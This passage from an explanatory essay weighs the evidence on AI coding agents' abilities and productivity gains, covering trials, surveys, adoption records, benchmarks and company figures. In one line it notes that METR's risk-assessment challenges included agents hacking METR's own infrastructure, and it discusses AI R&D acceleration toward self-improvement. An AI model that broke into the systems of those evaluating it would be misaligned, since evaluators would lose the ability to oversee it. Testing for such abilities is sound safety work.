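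The records of actual time can also be wrong, because they count a single message followed by a long gap as ten minutes of work. If the person spends 40 minutes of that gap reading the agent's code, the records miss most of the work and inflate the saving. They can also understate the saving, since someone who sends a message and leaves for lunch is still counted as working for ten minutes.

Deng treats the results as a soft upper bound on productivity gains. They measure uplift on new tasks, and only on those that people chose to give to Claude Code. In a sample of eight pull requests from one employee, work that the person would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time. Meetings dilute the gain further. If someone codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings, the overall gain is

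(4 × 4 + 4 × 1) ÷ 8 = 2.5 times.

The bound is soft because people may also save time with AI outside Claude Code.

Transcripts capture parallel work, which METR's trial handled badly. The employee with the largest saving averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once while working with Claude Code, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the other six. Running several agents may have saved that person time or led them to take on more low-value work, and seven people are too few to tell which. Deng suggests checking the method against a randomized trial, which would show how far the upper bound is from the real gain.

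Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Three AI models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken without AI, and Epoch AI added up the estimates for 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI on 8% of the days they were active, up from 1% in the last quarter of 2025.

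Nobody can do that much in a day by hand, but the models' estimates may be too high. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the combined estimate were 2.5 times too high, an estimated 24 hours of work in a day would really be 9.6. The increase in estimated hours is more convincing than the total, as long as the models' errors stayed about the same. Epoch AI also calls its figures an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

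### Asking people what AI is worth to them

Transcripts and time records can't measure the value of work, but researchers can ask workers about it directly in surveys. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said that AI had made them three times as fast. Three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR expected this gap if people use AI for many tasks that are quick but not very important.

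In two of its questions about value, METR asked people what share of their output they could have produced without AI and how long they would have needed to produce the same value without it. The questions were meant to be equivalent, but the answers differed noticeably, so the wording affected the results more than it should have. The sample is also unlikely to be typical, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and many other respondents came from its staff's own networks.

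METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the first trial, or they may have overcorrected. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains on two or more value questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Respondents thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The developers in METR's first trial had similar beliefs at about that time, and they overstated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents overstated their gains in value by the same factor, the range of 1.4 to 2 would shrink to

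1.4 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.9 and 2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.3.

The calculation shows that an error as large as one METR has already observed could remove most of the reported gain, though we have no strong reason to think the error was the same a year later, with different people and much better tools. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the value of someone's work better than that person can.

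### Comparing firms, or looking inside one

Economists can also compare firms that adopted AI at different times, which doesn't require anyone to stop using it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) did this with 718 firms and found that gains in coding translated only partly into gains in the firms' software output.

METR has also studied one company from the inside. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

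Such an assessment can cover effects that a trial of individual tasks would miss, such as whether a whole research programme moves faster. But it has no comparison group working without AI, so the 80% depends on the team's judgment about what else changed. Outsiders can't easily check that judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

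## What does adoption inside companies show about ability?

METR could study Anthropic from the inside because a company that runs agents records most of what they do. Outsiders usually get only a summary figure, such as the number of users or the share of code written by AI. People cite that figure as proof of what agents can or can't do, even though "adoption" can mean at least five different things.

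### Five things called adoption

| What people count | What a high figure shows about ability |
|---|---|
| Licences bought | A buyer expected the tool to be worth its price |
| People using the tool | Many people found it worth opening, or had to open it |
| Volume of output | The agent produces a lot of work, good or bad |
| Work kept without human repair | The agent does this kind of work to somebody's standard |
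| Business results | The firm gained, because of the agent or something else |

Licences are weak evidence of ability because they can be so cheap that a small benefit justifies buying them. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that business customers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each non-coding user. If an employee costs the firm $75 an hour, the tool pays for itself by saving one hour a month.

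The share of agents' work that people keep without repairing it comes closest to showing reliability, but companies seldom publish that figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives one for the company's own staff. In May 2026, Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks they gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. Success means the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. However, another Claude model judges success, and staff may change which tasks they give the agent as it improves.

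Business results matter most to the firm, but they are the weakest evidence of what an agent can do because other factors also affect them. For example, profits can rise because a competitor closed, or fall even when the agents do excellent work.

### Microsoft's rollout

In early 2026 Microsoft offered its engineers Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that run from the command line, where people type instructions to a computer. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of engineers for about four months. They had usage logs and a list of everyone with access, so they could identify who hadn't used the tools.

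The main estimate compares engineers who used either tool in the week of January 5 with engineers who never used one. All of them had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout. A statistical model, fitted to how the two groups' output moved together over the previous 15 months, used the non-users' output after January 5 to predict what the users would have merged without the agents. The users merged 24% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

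Nobody assigned the tools at random, and people who try a new agent in its first week are probably keener than most. The model allows for a constant difference between the groups, but not for a change that affected only the keen engineers in January, such as a new project. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues analysed the data as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found an effect of −1.1% (−10.6% to +8.6%). The 24% effect is well outside this range, so such differences are unlikely to explain all of it, though they could still explain a few points.

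The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more days. This is weaker evidence that the agent caused the increase, because engineers may open it whenever they have coding to do. They would then both use the agent more and merge more pull requests in weeks with more coding, even if the agent contributed nothing.

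All these engineers already had GitHub Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% gain comes from adding a command-line agent, not from AI as a whole. The gain is in the number of merged pull requests, and those pull requests could be smaller or worse than before. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they call quality the pressing open question. Hua's natural experiment found no clear benefit from a better model, but it compared one model with another, whereas Microsoft's engineers were adding a new kind of tool.

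Engineers were much more likely to try Copilot CLI if their colleagues used it. When more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager used it, an engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were 216% higher than when none did. If 4 in 100 engineers would otherwise have tried it that week, about 12 in 100 would with such colleagues. The researchers acknowledge that this may be because similar people work near each other. But if use spreads by example, a team that doesn't use an agent may just not have seen anyone use it.

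Use can also end for reasons unrelated to ability. Shortly after the study period, Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences and should move to Copilot CLI. The researchers stopped their analysis before then because the policy would have reduced Claude Code use.

### Traces on GitHub

Outsiders have no usage logs, so they look for traces that agents leave in public code. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for signs of more than 50 agents. These signs include recorded changes that list an agent as co-author, branch names that a particular agent uses, and instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which tell an agent how the project works. By February 2026, between 22% and 29% of the projects had such traces. Large, mature projects had taken up agents about as often as small ones.

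Developers can switch off most of these traces, and code pasted from a chatbot leaves none, so the method misses some use. But a project can also count as an adopter only because someone once added an instruction file. The 22% to 29% range therefore measures how widely agents have reached projects, not how much of the work they do there.

Raida (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, looked at how much. The study covers 25,264 agent pull requests in 2,361 popular projects between May and July 2025. The average is

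25,264 ÷ 2,361 ≈ 10.7 per project,

but the median project had only one or two, so a few heavy users account for most of the activity. In 42% of the projects, fewer than one contributor in 20 had anything to do with an agent's pull request. That share is partly low by construction, because Raida counted everyone who had ever contributed to a project, including people who left years ago. The data are also from the first months after several of these agents came out.

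### Nine-tenths of the code

The AI companies' own figures are far higher. Anthropic says that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of its merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. By September the share was over 90%, according to a summary of the company's amended stock-market filing by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*, 2026). This strongly supports a deployment claim, since one of the world's leading software companies has agents writing most of its code and keeps the results.

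Claude can write 90% of a company's code without succeeding 90% of the time. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 lines, and an engineer discards 600 of them and adds 44 by hand. The agent wrote 400 of the 444 lines in the final code, or 90%, even though the engineer discarded most of its output.

The 90% figure also doesn't mean that Claude does 90% of the work. If an engineer spends a day finding out what is wrong and then tells the agent which three lines to change, all three lines count as the agent's. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but the gap between 26% and 90% is much too large to ignore.

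A high share is also compatible with people writing as much as before, if the total has grown. The filing says that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of it, the rest would be

0.1 × 45 = 4.5 times

what an engineer wrote in 2024, when AI wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code. It is hard to believe that engineers now type four times as much by hand. For them to be typing no more than before, Claude's share would have to be at least 1 − 1/45, or about 98%. "Over 90%" allows for that, but it's also possible that the company's method credits some of Claude's code to people, or that the two figures count different things.

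### Does eight times the code mean twice the research?

Before the filing, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a July note on METR's site, Kwa (2026) tried to estimate by how much. The conclusion is his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

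Kwa starts with a formula like the one for the analyst's dashboards. Research output is proportional to

(code)^β × (other work)^(1−β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. He sets β at one half, and assumes that AI doesn't help with anything except code. If code then increases eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

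According to Kwa, the estimate hardly depends on whether extra code is useful without more ideas and experiments, because the answer also affects how researchers spend their time. If extra code were nearly useless, sensible researchers would spend less time coding and more on everything else. Code output could then have risen eightfold only if AI had made coding enormously faster per hour, which would have freed a lot of time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers would spend most of their day coding, and a much smaller speed-up would explain the same rise. The usefulness of extra code and the size of the speed-up therefore affect the estimate in opposite directions and nearly cancel out.

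Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one thing can replace another. It is low when the two are useful only together. The last column below applies Kwa's formulas to the later 45-fold figure.

| Elasticity | Coding speed-up per hour, if code rose 8-fold | Research output, if code rose 8-fold | Research output, if code rose 45-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 2.75 times | 3.7 times |
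| 1 | 8 times | 2.83 times | 6.7 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 2.91 times | 12.2 times |

The estimates in the third column agree closely by coincidence. Kwa explains that the effects cancel best when code has risen by a factor of about 7.4 (the square of the number *e*), and the older figure, 8, is close to that. At 45, the estimates range from under 4 to over 12, so the newer figure is much weaker evidence about productivity than the older one, even though it is larger.

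The estimated gain also depends on the assumed value of β. With the basic formula, the gain is more than twofold only if researchers used to spend over a third of their time coding, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa says that a half is roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable, and that he is very unsure about it.

Kwa also gives reasons why eight times the lines may not mean eight times the useful code. AI may need more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers who did some tasks with AI and some without wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 gives 4.4, and a version of the model in which AI helps less with important code then gives a gain of 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also produce a lot of code that is barely useful, or write more because it has become fun. He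 still thinks the gain is probably over two, with a central estimate of about 2.5.

One guess, in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that AI could write 90% of the code while making engineers less than twice as productive, because it lets them produce code of very low value with little effort. One reader objected that good companies still hold developers responsible for what they merge, so the guess would require a large fall in code quality. But well-written code can still have little value, for example if it produces a dashboard that nobody opens. The weakest part of Kwa's argument is probably the assumption that people divide their time well, since the developers in METR's trial kept using AI where it slowed them down. His calculation is a good reason to doubt that the productivity gain is trivial, but it doesn't show that the gain is more than twofold.

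### More code and faster progress

Even a researcher who gets 2.83 times as much done doesn't make a laboratory progress 2.83 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula in which the overall speed-up is the researchers' gain raised to the power 0.55, if computing power stays the same:

2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77.

In an outside assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. So Anthropic's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code, while its models improved perhaps twice as fast.

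In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Their time may therefore have limited the pace.

A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Here the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model, though it can also mean an AI system building its own successor. AI could be a major help to scientists while overall progress stays on its old trend, for instance if each improvement is getting harder to find. The safety report is better evidence about the speed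 of progress because it addresses that question directly, while an interview about a run of product launches has an obvious promotional side.

### Use without matching ability

If a company rewards people for using AI, usage figures partly measure the reward. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a Fortune report from April 2026 about a dashboard on which Meta employees competed to use the most tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The top user averaged 281 billion in 30 days, which would have cost more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. That works out at

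281 billion ÷ 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 108,000 tokens per second, day and night.

Nobody can read text nearly that fast. Much of it was probably repeated, since a harness resends the record of a task at every step. An agent that repeated the same steps for a week without making progress would rank high on a leaderboard based on the amount of text processed.

Managers can have a similar effect without a leaderboard. At Microsoft, the odds of trying Copilot CLI were 82% higher for engineers whose own manager used it. Those engineers may have been following a good example, or they may have taken their manager's use as a hint that they should use it too. Pressure can't explain all use, though. METR's second trial ran into trouble because developers refused to work without AI even when METR paid them.

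The best-known reversal was in customer service. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting customer service staff again so that customers could always reach a person.

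The original figure measured volume, and the arithmetic suggests that many of the conversations were easy. Dividing 2.3 million by 700 gives about 3,300 conversations a month for each agent, or over 150 per working day. Klarna had said that customers used to need 11 minutes to resolve a problem, so 150 conversations handled one at a time would take more than 27 hours. Either its staff had been handling several chats at once, or a large share of the AI's conversations were much shorter than a typical conversation with a human agent.

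Klarna kept the assistant after the reversal and in November 2025 credited it with the work of about 850 agents, so the reversal doesn't show that it had failed at those easy conversations. Klarna was wrong to infer from AI handling most of its chats that it hardly needed people, since the remaining third included the customers who most needed help.

### Ability without matching use

Agents may also be able to do much more than a company lets them do or can absorb. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) reports that one experienced engineer with four AI agents built a digital signature service at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco in three sprints of three weeks each. The bank had planned six sprints of work for four people. The engineer accepted 90% of the AI-written code without structural changes, and testers found only one defect after validation.

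The engineer's output per hour rose 5.4 times between the first sprint and the third by the bank's own measure, partly because the later work was of a kind that scores more points. But the average time from starting work to releasing it rose from 15 days to 18. Work had to wait for a slot in the final test environment, for a specialist to approve its accessibility, and for other teams. If three of those 18 days are coding and an agent reduces them to zero, the customer still waits 15. One project can't show what would happen elsewhere, and the engineer helped study this one, but the delay figures came from the bank's release platform, not from anyone's impression.

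Agents also struggled with the bank's older systems. Undocumented agreements between programs were the most common cause of rework, and the engineer's four years of experience with those systems made up for much of what the agents lacked. A company without such an engineer might conclude that the same agents were no good.

Anthropic expects code review to become the main constraint on its work if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website, so it is useful, but other checks are still needed.

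Liability gives companies another reason to keep people involved. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. A firm that is liable for its AI's mistakes may reasonably keep a person involved even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than its staff, because a mistake can cost far more than the time saved.

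People also stick with tools they know. Microsoft engineers who already used Copilot in their editors were more likely to try the command-line version. But once they had tried it, their odds of using it on at least five of the first 14 days were 12% to 15% lower than those of engineers who hadn't used Copilot in their editors. They may have found the editor version good enough and gone back to it.

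### Did 95% of company pilots fail?

In the summer of 2025, many newspapers reported an MIT finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had failed. The source was *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally and colleagues at Project NANDA, a group that began at MIT and develops infrastructure for AI agents. They reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences.

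The 95% figure concerns AI tools built or bought for a specific task. Of the organisations studied, 60% had evaluated such tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. The other 95% therefore includes all the organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the success rate was

5 ÷ 20 = 25%.

So the report's own numbers contradict the headline. Success meant that users or executives had noticed a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. That standard is demanding for a pilot a few months old, and it is vague because it relies on what people remarked on in interviews. The sample is also small. If the 5% came from the 52 organisations, it represents two or three of them.

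General-purpose chatbots did much better in the same report, where 40% of organisations had deployed them. Employees at more than 90% of companies said they regularly used personal AI tools for work, often when their company had bought none. A firm could therefore count as a failure even though its staff relied on AI every day. The report is reasonable evidence that few firms could point to a financial return from custom AI tools in early 2025, but poor evidence of what those tools could do. It also predates most of the agents now in use.

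### Official surveys and work outside software

Government surveys have much better samples, but their questions are broader. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Among large businesses, the share was 55%. These figures count a firm with one program that reads invoices the same as a firm with agents in every department, so they can't distinguish agents from older kinds of AI.

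The wording of a survey question also makes a large difference to measured adoption. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI in producing goods or services. In late 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, and the share answering yes rose from about one in ten to more than one in six. The old question had probably missed firms that used AI only for things like marketing or accounts, since AI hadn't become that much more capable between two rounds of the survey.

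Surveys of particular occupations give more direct evidence about the work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 600 scientists for Google, found that nearly half used some form of AI every day. On average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which went into more research. The seven hours may be a substantial overestimate, like the savings that developers reported in METR's first trial.

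The scientists' account of where their work is now delayed may be more reliable, because it doesn't require them to imagine a week without AI. They reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and strong demand for ways to check the AI's output.

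## Which evidence should settle which claim?

Adoption records can prove that agents write most of a company's code without showing that the company gets more done. The other kinds of evidence have similar gaps, so it helps to identify the claim before judging the quality of the evidence. In the table below, "confirm" and "refute" mean good evidence of that kind can settle the claim by itself. "Suggest" means it can only make the claim more or less likely.

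| Claim | Benchmark | Demonstration | Randomized trial | Adoption records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Confirm, if someone checks how the agent passed | Confirm, if outsiders can check the result | Suggest | Confirm, if the records show what the agent did |
| Reliability | Confirm or refute, for tasks like those in the set | Suggest | Suggest | Suggest, unless the records include the failures |
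| Productivity | Suggest | Suggest | Confirm or refute, for those people, tasks and tools | Suggest |
| Deployment | Suggest | Suggest | Suggest | Confirm or refute |

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that a test can be valid for one claim and useless for another. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers based on that work, suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. In one of its examples, a model does well on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that the model can answer olympiad questions, but a claim about broader abilities also needs evidence of things like common sense and adaptability.

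### The cells people dispute

A benchmark can confirm that an agent is reliable at a narrowly defined task. For example, to test the claim that an agent fixes at least 70% of small bugs in well-tested Python projects, a tester can draw bugs at random from such projects and have maintainers judge the fixes. That result would settle the claim, but it would not confirm one as broad as "agents reliably fix bugs", because real work is messier than a test. SWE-bench has serious problems with sampling and grading, but another benchmark need not have them.

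The slowdown METR measured doesn't prove that the agents of early 2025 couldn't do the work, though people also cite it as proof. We would expect a slowdown if the agents usually failed, but also if they usually succeeded and their work took a long time to check.

Adoption records could be the best evidence of reliability because the tasks are real, but only if a company recorded every task it gave an agent, including the ones people gave up on, and had someone independent judge the results. Anthropic's success rate for its staff's open-ended Claude Code sessions comes closest to this, but another Claude model judges the results.

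Demonstrations, by contrast, are disputed because people often help the agent. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) show how to deal with this in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple breathing-exercise app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything, and Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or technical faults and once because the agent lost track of login details it already had.

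The researchers listed each intervention and released the logs, so readers can decide how much of the result to credit to the agent. The agent clearly could do most of the job, but nobody knows how often it would succeed, since the researchers ran the full task only once.

### When does a failure count?

One success that other people can check disproves the claim that agents cannot do a task. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence for that claim, because the harness, the instructions or the grader may be at fault.

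CORE-Bench, for example, gives agents the code and data from published papers and tests whether they can reproduce the results. In late 2025 the Princeton team that made it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% in the team's standard harness. Nicholas Carlini, who later ran Anthropic's compiler project, then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team's post of December 3, reports that it scored 78% there. The team also found that the grader had rejected valid answers on eight tasks, and that a ninth was impossible because a dataset was no longer online. With those errors fixed, the score was 95%.

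So the harness accounted for 36 points of apparent failure and the grading for another 17. The remaining 5 points came from two tasks that the agent did fail. The team had checked the tasks by hand when it built the benchmark, but the best agents at the time scored about 20%, and few of them got far enough to be marked wrong for an unusual but correct solution.

A harness that works well for one model can work badly for another. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher in the Princeton harness than in Claude Code. The team isn't sure why the newer model was so different, though Anthropic may have tuned it to work well with Claude Code.

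Task instructions matter as much, because an agent can follow them fully and still fail a test that checks for unstated requirements, as in the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that OpenAI audited.

A failure therefore counts against an agent's ability only after a serious attempt, with a current model, a harness that suits it and instructions that mention everything the grader demands. Somebody also has to read the failed runs. Even then, failures only put a ceiling on the success rate. If an agent fails 20 independent attempts out of 20, the 95% upper limit is

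1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

An agent that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all 20 attempts more than a third of the time.

This leniency toward failure is appropriate only for claims that an agent can do a task at all. If a company says that its agent succeeds 90% of the time, 10 failures in 20 fair attempts refute that claim. The company can't blame the harness if it sells the agent with that harness.

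The rule could make "agents can do this" impossible to refute, since a believer can always ask for a better harness. Evaluators can avoid this by limiting the effort. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting costs alongside results, and failures can support a claim like "no agent we tried did this for under $1,000". After that, the believer has to produce a success.

### Faster than what?

A productivity claim needs a comparison with the same kind of work done without AI, but people often use benchmark scores instead. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a finding by Meimandi and colleagues that evaluations of agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims people base on them.

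Usage data can look like a comparison without being one. METR (2026) discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by roughly 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%, which makes them five times as fast. A standard economic formula then gives

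0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177.

The 80% time saving comes from a language model's estimates of how long each task would have taken by hand, and nobody did the tasks without AI. METR mainly objects that the tasks in Claude's records may be unlike the rest of the work in the same category. Suppose an office worker writes two kinds of memo, and Claude speeds up only the kind that summarises a document. The worker starts writing more summaries, and in the records memos take a fifth of the time, although the other kind takes as long as before. METR therefore thinks the estimate is probably too high.

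A randomized trial avoids this if the researchers fix the tasks before assigning AI, as Becker and colleagues did.

### How far should one result move us?

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be reliable, fixing 90% of a company's bug reports, or unreliable, fixing 50%. Its maker then releases an impressive demonstration. The chance of that happening is 95% if the agent is reliable, and 60% if it isn't, because the maker can try many times and film the best run. The probability that the agent is reliable rises from 50% to

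0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%.

Now suppose an independent tester draws 20 of the company's bug reports at random, and the agent fixes 17. The ratio between the chances of this result for the two kinds of agent is

(0.9¹⁷ × 0.1³) ÷ 0.5²⁰ ≈ 175.

If we start from even odds, the test alone makes it 175 to 1 that the agent is reliable. A sceptic who starts at 20 to 1 against would still be at about 13 to 1 against after the demonstration, but at almost 9 to 1 in favour after the test.

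The test is much stronger evidence against a 50% fix rate than for a 90% one, because an agent that fixes 80% of bugs is slightly more likely to score exactly 17 than one that fixes 90%.

How to interpret a score also depends on the grader. If the grader accepts every good fix but also half of the bad ones, the reliable agent will pass 95% of the time and the unreliable one 75%, so we would expect about 19 and 15 passes respectively. A score of 17 would then favour the unreliable agent by about 2 to 1.

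### Three ways to reconcile METR's results

In July 2025, METR acknowledged a tension between two of its findings. Its trial had found that AI slowed experienced developers down, while its research on time horizons had found that agents could complete tasks that take people an hour or two. METR considered three explanations: the trial understated what AI could do, benchmarks and anecdotes overstated it, or the methods were all sound but covered different tasks.

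The main later evidence that the trial understated ability is METR's follow-up, in which returning developers seemed faster with AI. But they had newer tools, so a speed-up in late 2025 doesn't show that the early-2025 measurement was wrong. A better argument that the trial understated ability is that developers in the first trial may not have got the most out of the AI they had. Becker and colleagues note that these developers used relatively little of the models' output, and that other ways of prompting might have made the AI more reliable.

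There is stronger evidence that benchmarks overstated ability. In METR's August 2025 test on two of the trial's projects, the agent's 38% pass rate was close to what its time horizon would predict, since it passed about half of hour-long benchmark tasks. But METR's staff estimated that making one of its attempts ready to merge would take 42 minutes on average, when the original developers had needed about 78 minutes for a whole task. That leaves

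78 − 42 = 36 minutes

to write the prompt, wait for the agent and read its code before the developer starts losing time. The estimate is rough, but it shows how an agent with a respectable score could fail to save an expert any time. The later maintainer study pointed the same way, though METR says only that the result makes the slowdown "slightly less surprising". As for anecdotes, the developers in the trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

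The third explanation, that the tasks differed, is partly right. In a talk summarised by the conference organiser AI Engineer, METR's Joel Becker contrasts agents finishing tasks alone with people using AI in their existing work. The developers in the trial also knew their code far better than the people METR timed for its benchmark. But the August comparison is evidence against the trial's tasks simply being harder to code, since, judged by the tests, they were about as easy for the agent as the benchmark's tasks. The tasks differed in how good the work had to be and how fast the person could have done it unaided.

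These explanations can all be partly true, and the second and third overlap. A test score overstates ability only when someone takes it to mean more than passing tests. METR says that many readers thought its time horizons covered all tasks, when METR meant only software tasks that a program can score.

### Why people trust one kind of evidence over the others

The best argument for standard tests is that other people can repeat them. Kapoor and colleagues cite the statistician David Donoho, who thinks shared benchmarks were the "secret sauce" behind machine learning's success over 50 years because they gave every research group the same target. Repeatability also makes mistakes easier to find. Carlini could run CORE-Bench himself, and the Princeton team checked his result in three days. If the 42% had come from a one-time expert panel, it might still be the accepted figure.

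People who prefer trials care about cause. In METR's trial, even the experts' average forecasts had the direction wrong, and it's hard to see how a benchmark or a usage record could have corrected them. The usual complaint is that trials cost too much, but the sums aren't enormous. The 143 hours of screen recordings that METR labelled were 29% of the time the developers spent, so their pay came to roughly

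(143 ÷ 0.29) × $150 ≈ $74,000.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on LessWrong, proposes giving people the latest agent and a set of 50 tasks that take about an hour each, at a cost of around $10,000 per new model. The author adds that each round needs different engineers, because someone who has already done a task will be much faster the second time. Repeating the set would show whether people with agents are getting faster. Measuring the gain over working without AI would still require a comparison group that doesn't use it.

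The case for market use as evidence is that people pay for what works. Customers know things that no tester does, such as which tasks matter and how much harm a mistake does. They also have to deal with the agent's failures, and they can stop paying. By early 2026, according to METR, Claude Code was writing about 4% of the changes recorded on GitHub. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. So many people would be unlikely to keep using tools that didn't help at all.

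The person who chooses a tool often doesn't pay for it or benefit from it. METR raises this problem with its own survey, which asked workers how much salary they would give up to keep AI. Most of the value of their work goes to their employers, so METR suggests asking employers instead, and taking AI away from some respondents for a month so that the question isn't hypothetical. A firm that renews an expensive contract after comparing teams with and without the tool, which is close to running a trial, would provide much better evidence than one that renews because its staff like it.

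### Putting several kinds together

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is an example of judging ability from several kinds of evidence at once. METR wanted to know what the most capable agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could do. According to its progress report, it drew on:

- information from the companies about how they used agents internally;
- six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and research on how benchmark results carry over to real work;
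- eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight;
- public information about how AI performs in the real world;
- noteworthy absences of evidence.

The benchmarks gave METR comparable scores, and the challenges covered work that a program can't easily grade. The information from companies showed what agents did in ordinary use and covered models that the public couldn't test. Disagreement between these sources is useful too, since it shows that a forecast based only on the software results would have been too high for the challenges that needed strategic judgment.

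Missing evidence can count when someone would probably have noticed or announced a success. Take another invented case, in which agents either can or can't run a profitable online shop for a year without help. If they could, we might think there was an 80% chance of having heard about a convincing example by now. Hearing nothing is then five times as likely if they can't:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5.

The argument is much weaker if nobody has tried, or if those who succeeded have reason to keep quiet. METR's access to nonpublic information helped with the second problem, because a company may tell an investigator things it would not announce publicly.

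### A date, a version and a standard

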